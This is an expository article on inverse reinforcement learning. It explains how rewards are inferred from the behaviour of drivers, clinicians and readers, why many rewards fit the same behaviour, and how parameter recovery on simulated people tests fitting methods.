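# Judging inferred rewards when no ground-truth reward exists

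## Inferring a reward from human behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone is pursuing from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL reverses this by starting with recordings of a person's behaviour and inferring a reward function that assigns higher numbers to what that person, called the demonstrator, wants more.

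One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that people find it hard to write objectives down. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but then has to keep tuning the reward so that the car also leaves a safe gap in front and doesn't cut in too close to the vehicle behind. Recordings of people merging already show how drivers balance these goals, so the designer may be able to infer the reward from them instead.

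A programmer who invents a reward and simulates behaviour from it can check an inferred reward by comparing it with the invented one. For a real driver, doctor or reader, there is no ground-truth reward to compare it with, so the evidence has to be indirect.

### One driver choosing routes

A driver goes from home to work each morning. Her state is the stretch of road she is on and her destination. Her actions are the turns she can make. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. On a road map these are trivial, since turning left puts her on the street to the left. Her policy is the probability that she takes each action in each state, which fully describes her driving habits.

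For the reward, analysts often choose some features, meaning measured aspects of a situation or action, and give each one a weight:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta_1 f_1(s,a)+\theta_2 f_2(s,a)+\dots+\theta_k f_k(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, the *f*s are the features and the *θ*s are the reward weights. Suppose this driver cares only about travel time and tolls, with weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per euro. She would then pay up to 25 cents to save a minute, or €15 an hour.

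A discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. For a single trip, modellers usually set *γ* to 1 and treat the destination as a place the driver never leaves and where she incurs no further penalty. In longer problems *γ* matters a good deal, and analysts often assume its value.

The situation has to include everything that affects the next choice, but in practice it rarely does. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity models, lists six possible explanations for a trip that seems to avoid a toll road. The driver may mind the price, have a deadline for dropping a child at school, lack access for her vehicle, have incomplete information, or be avoiding traffic. Or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible enough reward function can fit the recorded trip whichever explanation is correct.

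### The softmax choice model and the likelihood

People don't take the best available action every time, so the analyst needs a model of how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the softmax choice model, in which better actions are more likely and none has probability zero:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q_\theta(s,a)/\mu\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q_\theta(s,a')/\mu\}}$$

*Q* is the value of an action: its immediate reward plus whatever the person can expect to follow from it. The number *μ* sets how noisy the choices are. As *μ* shrinks towards zero the person always takes the best action, and as it grows she approaches choosing at random. Two further equations define *Q*:

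$$Q_\theta(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\theta(s')$$

$$V_\theta(s)=\mu\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q_\theta(s,a)/\mu\}$$

The first equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the situation the action leads to, averaged over the dynamics *p*. The second gives the value of being in a situation, which is a smoothed version of the value of the best action there. Each equation depends on the other, so a computer solves them together, for instance by working backwards from the destination.

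Suppose the driver reaches a junction where the motorway takes 12 minutes and costs €2, while the local road takes 23 minutes and is free, with no further choices on either. With the weights above, the motorway totals −4.0 and the local road −4.6. If *μ* is 1, she takes the motorway with probability 0.65. If *μ* is 0.1, she almost always takes it. Doubling *μ* and both weights does not change her behaviour, so analysts commonly fix *μ* at 1 and let the size of the weights reflect how consistent she is.

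Fitting goes the other way, from trips to weights. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions, here one trip. The likelihood of *N* trajectories is the probability that the model assigns to all the recorded choices at once:

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t=0}^{T_i}\pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$$

where *i* counts trajectories and *t* counts steps within one. Say the driver took the motorway on 80 mornings out of 100. The weights above imply 65, and the logarithm of the likelihood comes to about −55.8. Weights that imply 80 bring it up to −50.0, so the analyst prefers them.

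A fitting method automates this by guessing the weights, solving for *Q*, and adjusting the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. It then solves for *Q* again with the new weights, and repeats until no adjustment helps. For a reward built from weighted features, the direction of each adjustment is the recorded average of a feature minus the average that the current model predicts. If recorded trips take 20 minutes and the model's trips take 24, the weight on minutes has to become more negative. The two averages agree at the best fit. Because the fitting produces this agreement, it is not evidence that the reward is right, particularly as many different rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well.

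### The economists' version

Economists have estimated nearly the same model since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice (DDC). In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to sequences of choices. He also co-wrote a survey comparing the two literatures, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026).

Economists explain the randomness differently. In DDC, the driver picks the best option every morning, but she acts on considerations that the observer can't see, such as wanting to pass the bakery. The analyst treats these as random shocks added to the reward of each action. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values), the choice probabilities follow the softmax formula. Standard IRL instead assumes that the person gets a bonus for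 keeping her choices varied, measured by their entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that with matching scales the two explanations imply the same policy and the same probabilities for every trajectory, so no record of behaviour from that setting can distinguish them. Rawat and Rust find the entropy explanation psychologically odd, since it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own choices.

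The equivalence matters here because economists used the inferred rewards in ways that could expose mistakes. DDC developed around predicting what people will do under policies that don't exist yet, and such predictions can publicly turn out wrong. Rawat and Rust cite a model of the Danish car market in which researchers estimated preferences under some of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what would happen under lower ones. Past tax rates had varied too little to show this directly. Economists have at times checked such models against field experiments. IRL researchers mostly wanted machines that behave competently, so they only needed a reward that generates good behaviour, even if it wasn't the demonstrator's own.

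### Scoring a method when the true reward is known

Arora and Doshi explain why the distance between the learned reward and the true one is a poor score, even in a simulation, where the analyst knows the true reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, typically leaves the best policy unchanged but can make the distance very large. Two rewards that agree almost everywhere can also lead to very different behaviour.

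The junction shows both problems. For simplicity, suppose a driver always takes the better route, and her true weights are −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per euro. One method returns −0.4 and −1.6. Both weights are twice their true values, but the learned policy still correctly takes the motorway. Another method returns −0.2 and −1.2, which are closer to the true weights. However, the motorway now totals −4.8 against −4.6 for the local road, so the learned policy wrongly takes the local road.

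Comparing policies directly is an improvement, though counting the situations in which they differ gives every situation equal importance, and one wrong action at a critical moment can ruin the whole task. Arora and Doshi therefore settle on inverse learning error (ILE):

$$\text{ILE}=\lVert V^{\pi_E}-V^{\hat\pi_E}\rVert_p$$

The first term is the value of the demonstrator's policy in each situation, and the second is the value of the policy that is best under the learned reward. Both values use the *true* reward. The double bars combine the differences across situations into one number. ILE is the true value lost by following the learned policy instead of the demonstrator's. At the junction, the first method has an error of zero and the second has an error of 0.6.

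An ILE of zero applies to only one environment. If a third method had returned weights of −0.2 and −1.0, they would also have led to the motorway. But if the toll rose to €2.50, these learned weights would lead to the local road, while the true weights would still lead to the motorway.

Neither score can be calculated for real people, because the distance between rewards needs the true reward as one of its two inputs, and ILE needs it to value both policies. A log of behaviour contains situations, actions and the situations that followed, but not rewards. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the aim of IRL as a policy that performs close to the demonstrator's under the real reward, and notes that this reward is unknown. Using the learned reward instead doesn't help, because the learned policy is by construction the best one under that reward, so the calculated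 loss would be zero however wrong the reward was.

One score that Arora and Doshi describe, the percentage of recorded choices that the learned policy reproduces, can be computed without a ground-truth reward. But it measures the quality of the policy, not of the inferred reward. An imitation model, which predicts actions directly from situations and infers no reward, can score just as well.

### Three settings

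What would count as good enough depends on who wants the reward and why, and three settings differ usefully on this.

Drivers' routes are the best-developed application. A navigation company would use the inferred reward to recommend routes. Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted rewards on a road network with about 200 million situations, using features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type. The demonstrations were de-identified trips by people using the app's navigation. Once the reward for each stretch of road is in a database, a fast search can find the highest-reward route for any request. City planners want the same kind of quantity to predict traffic. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger,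 2019) describes how planners combine inferred travel costs with counts of how many people want to get from each place to every other. They also want the value of time, the exchange rate between minutes and money.

In intensive care, the demonstrators are clinicians. The situation would be a patient's vital signs, test results and treatment so far, and the actions would include giving fluid, raising the dose of a drug or waiting. The dynamics are a serious problem here because nobody knows exactly how a patient will respond, so the analyst has to estimate it. In one use of these models that Kang lists, a health economist wants to quantify the trade-offs between risk and benefit that physicians make in treatment decisions without spelling them out. A hospital might compare those trade-offs across its units. A developer might use the inferred reward as the objective for software that suggests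 treatments, and an error could then harm a patient.

On digital platforms, the demonstrators are users, and it is usually the company that wants to infer their reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of fiction published in paid instalments. At each episode, a reader weighs the price of access against the expected pleasure of reading on, and the text of the chapters is part of the situation in which the reader decides. The researchers used the inferred reward to simulate pricing rules, such as letting readers wait for free access or putting paywalls at the most gripping episodes. Drivers benefit when a navigation company infers their preferences correctly, but readers may just end up paying more when a platform does so.

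Predicting behaviour and recovering a reward call for different evidence. Tran and colleagues hold that trips not used to fit a model can show how well it predicts for the people and network studied. They hold that testing whether an analyst has recovered the reward itself requires either an intervention or data from a source whose true parameters are known.

Someone with a newly fitted reward can run seven checks, in roughly this order. The first is to simulate people with known weights and see whether the method recovers them, which is the only check where the true reward is known. With real data, the analyst can hold back some of the recorded behaviour and try to predict it, then generate whole trajectories from the fitted reward and compare them with the recorded ones. A harder test is to predict what people will do after a road closes or a price changes. Experts can inspect the weights,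 or a map of the inferred cost of each location, for anything that makes no sense. Refitting on other people, sessions or datasets shows whether the weights are stable. Finally, the people whose behaviour was recorded can say whether they would endorse what the reward recommends.

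## Deciding what a correct reward would mean

Before running any of these checks, an analyst has to decide what the reward is supposed to be right about. Someone who calls an inferred reward correct for a driver could be making any of four claims:

- It predicts which routes she will take while the roads and prices stay as they are.
- It predicts which routes she will take after the roads or prices change.
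- It describes what drives her. If it has a weight of −0.8 on each euro of toll, then tolls really do put her off by that much.
- It states what she values, so that someone who acted on it would be doing her a favour.

Each claim in the list is harder to support from a record of the driver's trips than the one before it, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A reward could accurately describe what a driver values and still predict her trips badly if she often does things she would rather not do.

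### Which uses need which claim

A forecaster who wants to know how busy the ring road will be next Tuesday only needs predictions for the existing roads. Similarly, if an engineer wants a machine to copy experts under the conditions in which they worked, it is enough to predict what the experts would do in those conditions. An imitation model may serve both as well as an inferred reward would.

A planner considering rerouting a main road needs predictions for a network that doesn't exist yet. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this need to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their decision rules to their circumstances. A government that changes the circumstances therefore also changes the rules, and a model that only summarises the old rules predicts badly. Cao et al. argue that many such predictions require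 the specific reward that people face, because a reward that merely fits their past behaviour may mislead.

Some researchers want the reward for its own sake. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the examples of a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse and a marketer who wants to know how much a website's visitors value various offers. Another example is a health economist who studies how physicians trade risk against benefit. All three need a description of what drives their subjects, and accurate predictions are only evidence that the description is right.

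Anyone who uses an inferred reward to act on people's behalf needs the claim that it captures their values. A developer who uses one as the objective for treatment software faces an added difficulty, because the recorded choices are the clinician's but the values that matter most are arguably the patient's. A navigation company needs only a weaker claim if it just offers the routes that similar drivers take, but it needs the claim about values if it tells users that these routes are best for them.

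A single study can rest on more than one claim. Rawat and Rust report that a study of the Danish car market found a combination of lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on petrol that would raise more revenue, reduce CO₂ emissions and leave most citizens better off. The revenue and emissions findings depend on predicting what people would buy and how much they would drive. The finding that most citizens would be better off also depends on the inferred reward measuring what is good for them.

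### Two rewards behind the same trips

Suppose a driver can take two routes to work. Road A leads to junction X, road B leads to junction Y, and a single road runs from each junction to her office. She takes road A on 88.1% of mornings. One analyst thinks she likes to pass the bakery at X, and infers reward 1, which assigns 2 to passing X and 0 to everything else. Another thinks she likes the trees along road A, and infers reward 2, which assigns 2 to taking road A and 0 to everything else.

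With a softmax scale *μ* of 1 and no discounting, road A totals 2 and road B totals 0 under either reward, so both analysts calculate the same probability of road A:

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}}=0.881$$

Recording more mornings will never give evidence for one analyst over the other. Now suppose the council diverts road A to junction Y and the driver knows this. Neither road passes the bakery any more, so reward 1 gives both roads a total of 0 and predicts that she will take road A with probability 0.50. The trees are still there, so reward 2 still predicts 0.881.

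These two rewards are observationally equivalent, meaning that they imply the same policy under the original dynamics. Every reward has infinitely many such equivalents, not just the rewards in the example with the bakery and the trees.

### Reward shaping

Let *h* be any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for the destination. Adding a term built from *h* to the reward produces a new reward:

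$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

The driver's reward now adds the discounted value of *h* at the next place she reaches, averaged over the dynamics, minus *h* at the place she is leaving. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping.

To see that it leaves her policy alone, guess that the value of each state falls by exactly *h*, so that *V′*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − *h*(*s*), and put the guess into the equation for *Q*:

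$$Q'(s,a)=r'(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,[V(s')-h(s')]=Q(s,a)-h(s)$$

The two sums over *h*(*s′*) cancel. The smoothed maximum then gives

$$V'(s)=\mu\log\sum_a\exp\{[Q(s,a)-h(s)]/\mu\}=V(s)-h(s)$$

which agrees with the guess. Every action available in a state has lost the same amount, *h*(*s*), and the softmax formula depends only on differences between actions, so all the choice probabilities stay the same.

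Reward 2 is a shaped version of reward 1. Suppose the 2 points for passing the bakery are a reward for being at X, and let *h* be 2 at X and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then adds 2 for taking road A, which leads to X, and subtracts 2 for leaving X. The subtraction cancels the original 2 points at X, so the driver now earns them for taking road A instead of for being at the junction.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on the state and the action, shaping produces every reward that fits a given softmax policy, and no others. The analyst can choose the value of each state freely, and each set of values corresponds to exactly one reward. For example, a network with 1,000 junctions and three turns at each has 3,000 unknown rewards. The probabilities at each junction sum to one, so the policy provides only 2,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,000 free, one per junction.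 On a network the size of the one in the Google Maps study, an unrestricted reward would have about 200 million free numbers.

### The log-policy reward

One member of the family is especially awkward for anyone who wants to treat a good fit as evidence. The softmax formula implies that *Q*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*) equals *μ* log *π*(*a*|*s*). Choosing *h* = *V* in the shaping formula therefore gives

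$$r'(s,a)=\mu\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

An analyst can calculate this reward without knowing anything about the driver's aims, by measuring how often the driver makes each turn and taking the logarithm of each frequency. In the example, road A gets −0.127 and road B gets −2.127. The difference is 2, so the softmax formula again gives road A a probability of 0.881. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, and it fits any softmax policy perfectly.

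The log-policy reward also makes her choice independent of where each road leads, because *h* = *V* sets the new value of every state to 0. If road A were diverted, or if it led to the next country, this reward would still predict that she takes it on 88.1% of mornings, since it only encodes her existing habits as a reward function.

### What the softmax assumption contributes

The ambiguity is worse if the analyst assumes that people always take the best action. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere then explains any behaviour, because every action is tied for best. They argue that a sensible method should return the whole set of rewards that fit, since finding a single one is trivial.

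Under the softmax model, a driver with a reward of zero would take each road half the time. This driver takes road A 88.1% of the time, so her reward cannot be zero. Once the analyst has fixed *μ* at 1, the same percentage implies that she values A at 2 more than the other road. If she always took the better road, her choices would not reveal the size of this gap, because she would choose A whether it was worth 0.01 more or 100 more.

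But turning a frequency into a number relies on the assumed pattern of mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this point about a related kind of data, in which people say which of two trajectories is better. Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than error-free ones do, because the error rate shows how close the two trajectories are in value. This extra information depends heavily on the noise having the precise form the analyst assumed.

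### Restrictions that produce a unique answer

Analysts usually want one reward, so they add restrictions until only one fits. Three are common.

An anchor action is one whose reward the analyst claims to know, usually zero. One anchor in each state is enough, because it fixes the one number that shaping leaves free there. A parametric form, such as weights on minutes and tolls, allows only rewards built from those features. The third restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the person's action.

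In the two-road example, an analyst might fix the rewards for road B and for the drive onwards from each junction at zero. The 2 points must then come from road A, which gives reward 2. If he assumes instead that rewards depend only on the state, the two roads must have the same reward, because the driver chooses between them from the same place. Junction X must then be worth 2 more than junction Y, and setting Y to zero gives reward 1. Each restriction produces a unique reward that fits perfectly, but the two rewards lead to opposite conclusions about the diversion.

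A parametric form works the same way. If the features are "passes X" and "uses road A", every recorded trip has both or neither, so the data determine only that the two weights add up to 2. Weights of 1 each would predict a probability of 0.731 after the diversion. Leaving out one feature makes the answer unique, but then the analyst's choice of features determines it.

The data can contradict some of these assumptions but can't confirm any. With one anchor per state, there are exactly as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities, so some reward always fits perfectly, and the fit can't show whether an anchor is wrong. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. A study of serialised fiction they describe anchors the option to stop reading at zero. This is reasonable, but if stopping is worth more to a reader on a busy morning than on an idle evening,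 the error ends up in the inferred value of the episodes.

Observed behavior can at least refute the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if the policy satisfies a system with more equations than unknowns. Suppose two lanes connect the same pair of junctions. Under the assumption, a driver should use them equally often, so one who takes the left lane 80% of the time refutes it. But the driver who loves the trees along road A would pass this test, and the analyst would attribute the reward to the bakery instead of the trees. Observed behavior can also refute a parametric form, if no choice of weights comes close to the recorded frequencies.

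Some methods restrict the reward to depend only on the state. Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns one function for the reward and a second for the shaping term, then discards the second. Rawat and Rust explain that the method is guaranteed to recover the true reward, up to a constant, when each action has a deterministic outcome and the reward depends only on the state. They think economic applications rarely satisfy these conditions. A toll, for instance, makes the reward depend on the action of taking a particular road.

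A fixed deadline can also help an analyst identify the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which decision problems make this possible. They assumed that the outcome of each action is certain, that the task ends after a known number of steps with nothing further to gain, and that the reward stays the same throughout. Choices on the last step depend only on immediate rewards, because no later steps remain. Future rewards matter more when the deadline is further away, and the resulting change in behaviour helps to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

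This works only on networks where the person can reach every state and the lengths of the loops have no common factor greater than one. If every loop had an even number of steps, the states would split into two groups that the person visits alternately. Adding to the rewards in one group and subtracting a matching amount in the other would then not change the behaviour. Cao and colleagues extend the result to actions with uncertain outcomes and to any known final reward.

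A nurse's shift has a fixed end, so the result might apply there if her priorities don't change as she gets tired. A drive to work has no fixed length because it lasts until the driver arrives, and an episodic novel may have no final instalment yet. The other main way to identify the reward is to watch the same person under sufficiently different dynamics.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the analyst wants to calculate from the reward. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by grouping all the rewards that would have produced the same data. If every reward in a group gives the same result, the analyst can infer the wrong one and still get the right answer.

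For the driver, the shaping formula is enough to work out most cases:

| What the analyst wants | Do all shaped versions agree? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Route probabilities on the same roads | Yes | Shaping leaves the policy unchanged |
| The best route on the same roads | Yes | Every route from home to work gains or loses the same total |
| Route probabilities after a road closes | Yes | The driver loses an option, but the remaining roads lead where they did before |
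| Route probabilities after a new toll of known weight | Yes | The toll lowers every candidate reward by the same amount |
| Route probabilities after a road is diverted | No | The shaping term relied on where the road used to lead |
| The cost of one location on a map | No | Shaping moves cost between locations |

So a changed setting isn't always a problem. If the council puts a €1 toll on road A, and the analyst knows that each euro lowers this driver's reward by 0.8, rewards 1 and 2 both predict that she will take it with probability 0.769. The analyst still needs a source for the 0.8, and to predict her response to a closure that causes traffic jams elsewhere, the analyst also needs a trustworthy weight on minutes. Rawat and Rust cite recent work in economics that reaches a similar conclusion, that analysts can determine some predictions about new policies without determining the reward.

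The inferred reward can be almost completely ambiguous when actions lead to new outcomes. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state, the action and the action's outcome. An analyst can then assign any reward to an outcome that never occurs in the data, and can shift reward between an action's possible outcomes as long as the average stays the same. For softmax policies, these changes and shaping together account for all the ambiguity.

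They then prove that, wherever the dynamics change, for any choice of average values for the affected actions, some reward gives those values and still fits the original behaviour perfectly. Before the diversion, nobody had driven along road A and arrived at Y, so a reward of −5 for that trip fits every recorded trip. It predicts that after the diversion she will take road A on 0.7% of mornings.

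This is a worst case, and it assumes the reward can depend on the outcome. An analyst with good reasons to rule out a reward of −5 can do better, but those reasons have to come from outside the recorded trips. Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for using rewards in a new environment if it is similar enough to the original.

Rewards inferred from intensive care decisions are particularly vulnerable to changes in the effects of treatment. If a hospital starts using a drug formulation that patients respond to differently, the same action has new consequences. A reward that predicted the clinicians' choices perfectly under the old formulation might predict them poorly under the new one.

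The claim about what drives a person leaves the least room for differences between the inferred reward and the person's actual reward. Amin and Singh would still accept a change of units or zero point, because it doesn't affect what someone who always takes the best action does in any environment, provided the task has no end. They wouldn't accept a difference like the one between the bakery and the trees, which a further experiment could expose.

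Most of these results assume unlimited data, and all of them assume that people choose exactly according to the model. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely do, and a wrong model of choice can make a person's mistakes look like preferences. Even with a correct model, identifying the reward would not establish the claim about values. If an analyst proved that cliffhangers keep a reader paying for the next episode, the reader might agree and still wish that cliffhangers didn't have that effect.

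## Testing the method on simulated people

Suppose an analyst has fitted the driver's trips and obtained weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per euro. Before he interprets them, he should test his method on simulated drivers. He can choose their weights, simulate their trips, and check whether fitting those trips recovers the weights he chose. Psychologists call this parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend it before anyone draws conclusions from fitted values. When recovery fails, they suspect either too little data or a bug in the code, and in their experience bugs are fairly likely.

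### From known weights to recovered weights

The analyst first chooses true weights for the simulated drivers. Wilson and Collins advise matching the range he found when fitting real people's data, or the range in earlier studies if he hasn't fitted any yet. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* did this by fitting a smooth distribution to the parameters estimated for its participants and drawing simulated participants from it. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reused the fitted values of its 73 participants directly.

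Each simulated driver then makes as many decisions as a real one, in the same situations. For routes, this means the same homes, destinations, roads and traffic. The junctions can't all be the same, because a simulated driver who turns left where the real driver turned right meets different junctions afterward. The analyst refits the model with the same code he used on the real trips and plots each recovered weight against the true weight used in the simulation. If recovery is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal.

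He should report the bias (the average of recovered minus true), the spread of the errors around that average, and the correlations between the estimates of different weights. Many studies instead report the correlation between true and recovered values. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* calls anything below 0.5 poor and anything above 0.9 excellent. This correlation can mislead on its own, because a method that halves every weight still gets a correlation of 1. It also depends on how much the simulated people differ. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.32 and the true weights have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.95. If the true weights have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it is about 0.53, although the errors are the same size.

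The range therefore matters, and even the fitted range is somewhat too wide, because fitted weights include estimation error. In the second case, the fitted weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.38. An analyst who simulated drivers with that much variation would find a correlation of 0.76 and conclude that the method separates real drivers better than it does.

Recovered rewards are also hard to compare with the true ones, because equivalent rewards can contain very different numbers. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had to process the recovered weights in two steps before comparing them with the true weights. Analysts who avoid this processing by using an anchor action normally use the same anchor for simulating and for fitting, so the recovery will look good whether or not the anchor is right for real people.

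### How many choices are enough

In simple cases the analyst can work out the error without simulating anything. Say two routes differ only in that one takes five minutes longer. The driver's weight of −0.2 per minute is −1 per five minutes, so if the analyst measures time in units of five minutes, the routes differ by one unit of a feature with a weight of size 1. She takes the shorter route with probability 0.731. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is approximately

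$$\text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)\,x^2}}$$

where *N* is the number of choices, *p* is the probability of the better option and *x* is the difference in the feature. With 50 choices this gives 0.32, and with 500 it gives 0.10. Fifty commutes take about ten working weeks, after which the analyst's 95% interval would typically run from −0.33 to −0.07 per minute. After 500 commutes, or roughly two years, it would run from −0.24 to −0.16.

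Larger weights are harder to estimate. A driver with a weight of −1 per minute would take the shorter route with probability 0.993. In about 71% of simulated sets of 50 mornings, she would never take the longer one. In those sets, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight grows, so there is no finite best estimate. Wilson and Collins found something similar when they simulated people choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. They recovered the parameter for how consistently people choose the option they value more well when it was between 1 and 10, but less well outside that range, where their estimates of learning speed were also worse.

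Now suppose that longer routes also have more traffic lights, and that across the driver's choices the two features correlate at 0.95. In linear regression, this multiplies the standard error of each weight by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.95^2}}\approx 3.2$$

With 50 choices, the error grows from 0.32 to about 1.0, which is as large as the weight itself. The analyst would need about ten times as many choices to bring the error back to 0.32. This factor of ten is approximate in a softmax model, because the information in each choice also depends on how close the options are in value. Simulating the actual routes gives a better estimate.

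The same simulations show whether there is enough data to compare people. Suppose two clinicians give the same risk weights of 1.0 and 1.5, and each decision again involves a difference of one unit. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the difference between their weights about 18% of the time with 50 decisions from each clinician, and about 90% of the time with 500.

### What failure looks like

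**Weights that trade off.** At the junction where the motorway saves 11 minutes and costs €2, weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.8 per euro put the motorway ahead by 0.6, and so do weights of −0.1 and −0.25. If most of the driver's choices resemble this one, the refitted pairs will lie along a line, with both weights too large or both too small. The difference matters to a city planner because the original pair values the driver's time at €15 an hour and the other at €24. An analyst might also report that drivers who hate delay also hate tolls, when the estimation method created that correlation. Wilson and Collins therefore advise giving the simulated people uncorrelated weights, so that any correlation in the recovered weights must come from the method or the data.

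Different combinations of reward weights and beliefs can also explain the same behavior. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) use movements such as throwing or reaching to infer both what people expect and what they want to avoid. When they tested their method on simulated people, they found that the two could be hard to tell apart. For example, someone who keeps throwing short may expect the target to be near, or may dislike the effort of throwing farther.

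**Estimates stuck at the prior.** A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a distribution of weights that the analyst considers plausible beforehand, and updates it with the data. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the data alone would give a standard error of 0.32, the estimate moves on average about 91% of the way from 0 to the true weight. With a standard error of 3, it moves about 10% of the way, and the points on the plot form a nearly flat band. The estimates for real people would then look precise and similar to each other, and an analyst who skipped the recovery might conclude that everyone wants the same thing.

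An analyst can't learn the weight of a feature that never varies. If both of the driver's routes always have the same toll, every toll weight fits the driver's choices equally well. A Bayesian fit then returns the prior, and a maximum-likelihood fit returns a more or less arbitrary number. If a platform charges the same price for every episode, the analyst can't separate readers' dislike of the price from their general wish to read on. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, their error stayed above 5 even with the best choice of maze. Letting the experimenter build new walls between observations helped identify the reward.

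The value of one parameter can make another irrelevant. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) simulates people who mix learning from rewards with a habit-like effect of their own past choices. If someone gives rewards no weight, their learning speed doesn't affect their choices, so the study leaves that person's learning speed out of the recovery scores. Recovery could still be poor when the weight on rewards was low but not zero, even though the researchers fitted the right kind of model.

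### Recovery in studies of people and animals

A study can report good recovery without testing the reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, analysed 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method infers both a reward and how many steps ahead each person plans in each situation. To test recovery, they held the reward fixed, simulated each participant on the same maps or traffic scenarios, and refitted only the part that determines planning depth.

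On the crossing task, the method recovered how much a simulated person's planning depth shifts between safe and dangerous situations with a rank correlation of 0.90. On the highway task, the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.84. For a second measure, how strongly planning depth depends on the situation overall, the correlation was only 0.59 on the crossing task.

Kim and colleagues also ran a control that other studies could copy, simulating people whose planning depth did not depend on the situation. The true value of the second measure was therefore zero, but refitting returned a median of 0.25, compared with 0.43 under the participants' own fitted models. The measure's correlation with anxiety was −0.295 among the real participants and −0.24 in the control simulation. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation of about this size can arise even if nobody's planning depth depends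 on the situation, a problem that a recovery correlation alone would not have revealed.

Other studies do test the reward, but in a different setting from the real one. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, infer separate rewards for mice seeking water, going home and exploring in a maze with 127 locations. They tested their method against a known answer in a 5×5 grid, where a simulated animal heads for a goal but may give up after running into barriers. They scored each method by the value lost, as inverse learning error does, and wrote that theirs did best both when the animal pursued the goal and when it gave up. But their table shows that when the animal pursued the goal, a simpler method that infers a single reward had a lower error, at 2.06 against 2.40 for theirs. Their method did do better when the animal gave up, with an error of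 5.60 against 6.74.

Even a clear win on the grid would be weak evidence about the maze, because the grid had 25 squares, two aims and 1,024 simulated trajectories, whereas the maze data had 238 trajectories and the researchers fitted three aims. A matched test would put simulated mice with the three fitted rewards into the maze and record 238 trajectories of the same length. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also starts with simulated environments with known rewards and then moves to real mice.

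The amount of simulated data also needs to match the amount of real data. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) approximately recovered the costs and beliefs of a simulated foraging animal from 5,000 time points, and attributed the remaining error to limited data. This is encouraging for a study with that many observations per animal, but not for one with 50 commutes per driver.

### Which rival model wins

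Analysts often fit several models and keep the best one. To test this step, they simulate people from each model, fit every model to every simulated dataset, and count how often each one is chosen. This test is called model recovery, and the table of results is called a confusion matrix.

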